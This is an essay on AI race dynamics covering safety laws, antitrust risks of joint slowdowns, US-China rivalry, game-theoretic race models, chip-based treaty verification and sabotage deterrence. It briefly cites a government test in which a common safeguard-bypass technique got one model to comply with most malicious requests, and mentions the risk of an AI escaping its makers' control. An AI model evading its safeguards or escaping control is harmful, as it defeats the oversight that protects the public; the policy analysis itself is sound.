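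An inspection of one company also cannot reassure that company about its rivals. Anthropic's competitors now know roughly how quickly it is advancing, but Anthropic has no comparable assessment of them. The findings may not reassure the competitors either. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. In some of the single-race models, companies that learn they are close behind a leader cut their precautions to overtake it. If evaluators at every leading company reported on the same schedule, each company would at least not have to guess whether its rivals were honouring a common limit.

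### Laws that bind every large developer

A law can remove the competitive disadvantage careful developers face by making careless ones pay the same costs. If one company spends $20 million a year on audits and its rivals spend nothing, it has $20 million less for everything else. If all of them must spend it, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage. A law also doesn't depend on trust between the companies if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain.

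California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents, The Paypers reported in November 2026. A similar law in Illinois also starts in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

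These laws mostly help others see what a developer is doing. They don't limit how fast developers may build models or set how safe a model must be. California fines a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But the developer may revise the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, and it takes less legal risk by promising less. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking this law, as long as it explained the change.

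The fines are small compared with the largest developers' revenues. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its second-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. A fine of that size may be enough to make a company file a report on time, because filing costs little and a public violation is embarrassing.

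Enforcing a waiting period through fines alone would require large fines. Suppose that using a new model 60 days early would raise the revenue of a company of Anthropic's size by 1% over the following year. At Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rate, that is about $460 million. If inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion to deter a violation. A court order to withdraw the model could deter violations without such a large fine, because it would take away the gain itself.

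Another gap is that New York's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells nothing, even though it counts as a full competitor in theoretical models of an AI race.

A federal law could cover all American developers and replace differing state deadlines with a single deadline. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, it is backing four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. It also wants to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support".

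### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Until a law sets a common limit, companies that agree on one among themselves risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell. An oil cartel, for example, can raise the price of oil by pumping less of it. AI companies that agreed to delay better models would similarly give customers less than competition would have, and could spend less on research while charging the same subscription.

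Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled against an association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial and does not let competitors decide otherwise for themselves.

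Antitrust law prohibits agreements, so a company may slow down alone, and several may do so if each decides independently. Independent decisions are hard to distinguish from an agreement when restraint is conditional, because a developer that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do has made something close to an offer. Joint restraint is more stable when companies monitor one another and retaliate against any that stops cooperating, but the same behavior keeps prices high in Ivaldi and colleagues' account of collusion.

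The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would need more evidence than approving social media posts. They might point to Altman's interview with Fortune, in which he declined to reveal "private discussions" about a joint plan. But those discussions may have been about safety methods rather than the pace of development, and an executive's expectation of an agreement does not prove that one exists.

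Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, describing some of the most useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before working on safety. The two positions are compatible because companies can admit evaluators, publish test methods and warn one another about dangerous failures without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A shared speed limit or a common date for a pause is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

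The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies which conversations they regard as harmless, while remaining free to prosecute price-fixing disguised as safety work. But guidance does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing, so it would help more with the exchange of safety research than with an agreement on the pace of development, where the legal risk is greatest.

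The White House's involvement in the accord does not remove that risk either, since a president's encouragement does not suspend antitrust law. The accord is probably safer because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

Antitrust law also limits how competitors may punish one another, as the chemical industry found with Responsible Care. The more effectively companies penalise a defector from an industry agreement, the more they resemble a cartel. A statute avoids this problem because the state imposes the penalty and the companies need no agreement with one another. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a statute.

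### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded to the September endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

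Compliance costs give the suspicion some basis. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue at Anthropic's second-quarter rate would spend about 0.02%. Large companies also have more lawyers and more influence over how regulators write rules. Berkowitz adds a political motive, since endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Senator Bernie Sanders was already calling for a ban on the most advanced AI.

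Supporters of common rules reply that legislators can exempt small companies, as New York does. An exemption protects start-ups from the cost of audits, but whether a limit on development itself would favour the leading companies depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose the leading developer has reached a capability of 10 and a smaller rival has reached 7. Under a ceiling of 10, such as one of OpenAI's thresholds, the leader has to wait until it shows that it has the safeguards to go further, and the rival can catch up in the meantime. Under a uniform speed limit that lets every developer advance by one unit a year, the rival stays three units behind for as long as the rule lasts. A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models would avoid this, because followers could advance at full speed until they caught up with the leader.

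Sacks's test of sincerity is also less revealing than it sounds, because sincere and cynical companies would probably both keep racing. In a stag hunt, a developer that sincerely prefers joint restraint may still refuse to slow down alone, because it would fall behind without making the race safer. The pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI have since made without a common rule are some evidence of sincerity, though they were short.

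A rule's effects matter more than companies' motives for supporting it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms ask for regulation out of self-interest, because it relieves the pressure to race. A rule that relieves this pressure may also serve the public, but one that merely raises costs for newcomers does not. Legislators can tell the two apart by asking whether the rule would require the leading companies to change anything they do now.

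### A discovery that two rivals withheld

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both now plan to move to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record reported that American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

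This restraint is easier to sustain than a joint slowdown. A company that published its method would win scientific credit but endanger its own systems and customers, so it would gain little, and everyone would notice immediately. Because each company has its own version of the discovery, neither falls behind by keeping quiet. Keeping a security flaw secret also doesn't deprive customers of a product, so it looks much less like a cartel.

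Outsiders would notice if the weaknesses were published, but they still might not be able to detect someone secretly using them to read other people's messages. The statement also does not bind other developers. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a short time, so a third with similar models may well do the same, and it might publish or sell them.

The two companies need to keep the secret only until banks, governments and software makers have replaced the vulnerable algorithms. After that, the methods lose most of their value to an attacker.

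## Rivalry between states and the argument from China

American laws do not bind Chinese developers, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Opponents of restraint conclude that if American companies slow down, they will only hand the lead to Chinese ones.

### The argument in its strongest form

The argument is strongest when the lead serves safety as well as national power, as in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). The paper argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could replace those people. It adds that a government with the best models could put them to military use within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the paper says, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own.

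Anthropic adds that a close race would make safety harder. American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. It expects safety talks with China to go best from a position of strength. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

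The case for slowing China does not by itself justify abandoning restraint at home, since a longer lead would leave more time for precautions. The argument against restraint needs three further premises: that the lead is too short to leave time for safety work, that whoever comes first gains a great deal, and that China would not slow down in return.

### How much of the lead restraint would use

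Anthropic put the American lead over China at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States paused alone, the pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

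The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anthropic attributes the smaller gap in models to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

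Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* how long particular constraints would delay AI progress. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the company kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

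If the lead is six months, the 14-day wait would use 8% to 15% of it. The legal waiting period would use a third of it by the time AI research was automated, and well over half by the later milestone. The premise is therefore a weak argument against the constraints companies have accepted so far, but a much stronger one against the law Amodei proposes.

Even these shares may be too high. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, slower progress by American labs would give them less to copy. They would still catch up with existing models but would find it harder to overtake them.

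### What the first to arrive would gain

The largest claims about what a state could gain from leading in AI come from military strategy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI lets it escape nuclear retaliation and dictate terms to everyone else. The state might escape retaliation by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building an effective missile defence. A smaller advantage would be a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure but leave its nuclear deterrent intact. Nobody has shown how likely these possibilities are.

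The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December give the premise some support. A state that found such weaknesses first and kept them secret might read other countries' messages until those countries changed their algorithms.

Anthropic itself describes the rivalry as a continuing contest with no finish line, one that also depends on how widely each country uses AI and sells it abroad. If that is right, a country that loses the lead can regain it, and models of continuing races fit the rivalry better than winner-takes-all models.

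*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the assumption that a country becomes more secure by racing without safety rules. An AI system that escapes its makers' control gives them no advantage, so the chance of escape reduces the expected value of building it first.

### Whether China would slow down too

Part of the evidence that China would not reciprocate is the conduct of its companies. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Practice varies, however, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data in 2026. Company practice is also weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would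 keep an agreement, because the government could order companies to comply.

The two governments have so far agreed on steps that require little of them. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi also offered to work jointly against the misuse of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had made clear which incidents should be reported through the channel.

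In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent also expected the countries to share methods for testing models before release. Neither country can check whether the other keeps humans in charge of its weapons, but each has its own reasons to keep them in charge.

Trump and Xi have both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. In September, Trump was reluctant even to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese official could cite that reluctance as proof that the United States would not reciprocate a slowdown. Washington has not publicly offered a mutual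 slowdown, so the premise that a rival would not reciprocate remains untested.

### How talk of a race can help to start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous in itself. Such talk can make each side feel less secure, discourage cooperation and encourage the haste it describes.

The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the payoffs in the opening section, a player is careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Suppose two states each put that chance at 60%, and speeches about winning the race lower both estimates to 40%. Both states then go fast, and each takes the other's speed as proof that the speeches were right.

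Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would back down. The United States instead sped up its own programme and had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. Fear of a German atomic bomb had similarly driven the United States to develop its own. Albert Einstein later regretted supporting that work, since the Germans did not succeed in building a bomb.

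Rivalry has other causes besides rhetoric. Anthropic points out that China began its large chip programmes years before the United States restricted exports. But a public call for a "commanding lead" may persuade Chinese leaders that losing would be intolerable, and in the race models, states that believe this cut back on safety.

### When a lagging state gambles

A larger lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level and either waits or deploys a technology no more capable than its knowledge allows. The most capable version a state can build is the riskiest to deploy, because the state has had the least time to understand it, but a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. A state's payoff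 is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is its enmity (between 0 and 1). If there is a disaster, both states receive −1.

A simplified case shows when the laggard takes a chance. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability *d*, wins with probability *w*, and otherwise still loses. Deploying is better when

*e*(*d* + *w*) > *d*.

If gambling gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning and carries a 10% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles when its enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5%, it gambles when its enmity is above 0.67.

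A laggard that catches up can deploy the same weak version more safely because it understands that version better. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a tie can be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, it holds back while behind, and the danger rises if it catches up. A leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

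China is only months behind, which makes it a capable laggard. Widening the lead would reduce the danger if it left China no realistic chance of winning by rushing, but a lead that only frustrated China could increase the danger. Export controls may both lower China's capability and raise its enmity. Stafford and colleagues caution against a general policy of widening or narrowing such gaps, and suggest that it may work better to reduce enmity, which never adds to the danger in their model.

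They also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits if deploying would carry slightly more than a 17% risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk to just below 17%, both states deploy their most capable versions at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster rises.

### Whether states should know where they stand

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state keeps the capability it starts with and can improve its position only by giving up safety. If its capability minus its safety level is *k* higher than its rival's, it wins with probability

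1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. Suppose two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if *m* is 2, and to 88% if *m* is 20.

These numbers show why Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. Armstrong and colleagues base their warning about openness on the extreme case of decisiveness, in which the better performer always wins.

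The two models of state rivalry also treat close races differently. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a tie is the most dangerous position because catching up only makes the contest closer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that catches up has also learned how to deploy more safely.

Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was concealing its work and spending heavily to finish sooner. If AI follows the same course, telling rivals about capabilities is safest early on and may become dangerous near the end of the race.

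But the model leaves out agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when states can respond to each other over time, information may help them cooperate, as it does for the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### Two ways to make an agreement hold

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those once common in refrigerators. Members stopped trading in these chemicals with non-members and restricted imports of products that contained them. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions changed countries' incentives to join. If a country saves 5 by staying out but loses 1 for every member that closes its market, it does better outside when there are three members but inside when there are six. Once enough countries have joined, the rest want to join too, and eventually every country did.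 It also helped that manufacturers found substitutes and richer members paid part of the poorer ones' costs.

Advanced chips could play a similar role if the countries that make them sold them only to members of an AI agreement. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it cannot use that as a threat. It could offer to sell them if China joins, though that offer may be losing its value. Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own.

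Nuclear arms control relied on inspection. Under the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia limited themselves to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data on their missiles and bombers. These weapons are large and few enough to count. Because each side kept more than a thousand warheads, neither had to fear that a few hidden missiles would defeat it. But inspection could not protect the treaty from worsening relations. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

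Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and get access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This exchange can make the pact worth keeping without an outside enforcer. When the prize for leading is large, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is a suitable size.

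### What inspectors could check

Chips are the part of AI development that states could most easily track, as they track missiles under arms control treaties, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose tracking new chips from the factory and finding existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Under their proposal, any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

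The proposal bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10²². An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. One hidden group of 16 chips therefore poses little danger, but a state that could link a hundred such groups efficiently would reach the upper limit in about two weeks.

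Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference. Inspectors might also learn secrets that help their own country. Chips that could securely report their own use would make inspection less intrusive, but engineers still have to develop them.

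Ideas are much harder to inspect. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power restricts capability less every year. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such algorithms and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, which could miss a small, loyal team. Copies of finished models are also easy to hide. Inspection could therefore verify a limit on large training runs better than a promise to stop improving AI.

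An agreement could also begin more modestly, with common standards for testing models. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries need such standards to compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

### Leading, pausing, halting or threatening

Amodei wants to keep the lead and use part of it for safety. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes to coordinate with these states eventually, as the third step of his plan. His strategy works only if researchers can make AI safe in the time the lead provides.

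Lifland doubts they can. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

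A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because the country that pauses gives up some of its lead. That loss also limits how long the talks can last. Three months of fruitless negotiation would use up as much as half of a six-month lead, and China could prolong the talks to catch up. A fixed end date and early tests of good faith, such as an exchange of data on chips, would reduce that danger.

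Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Other countries would have to join, because the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

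Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect neither trust nor a treaty, argue that a state threatened by a rival's bid for dominance will sabotage it, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the prisoner's dilemma of the opening section, going fast against a careful rival yields 5, compared with 3 when both sides are careful. If sabotage reduced the 5 to 0, a 40% chance of it would lower the average to 3 and remove the temptation to go fast.

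*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat deters only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. It cites the cyberattack by the United States and Israel on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. Iran could not respond in kind against an American programme, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better defences against hacking and covert sabotage could leave missile strikes as the only threat. A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and risking a war, and it might misjudge how close the rival was.
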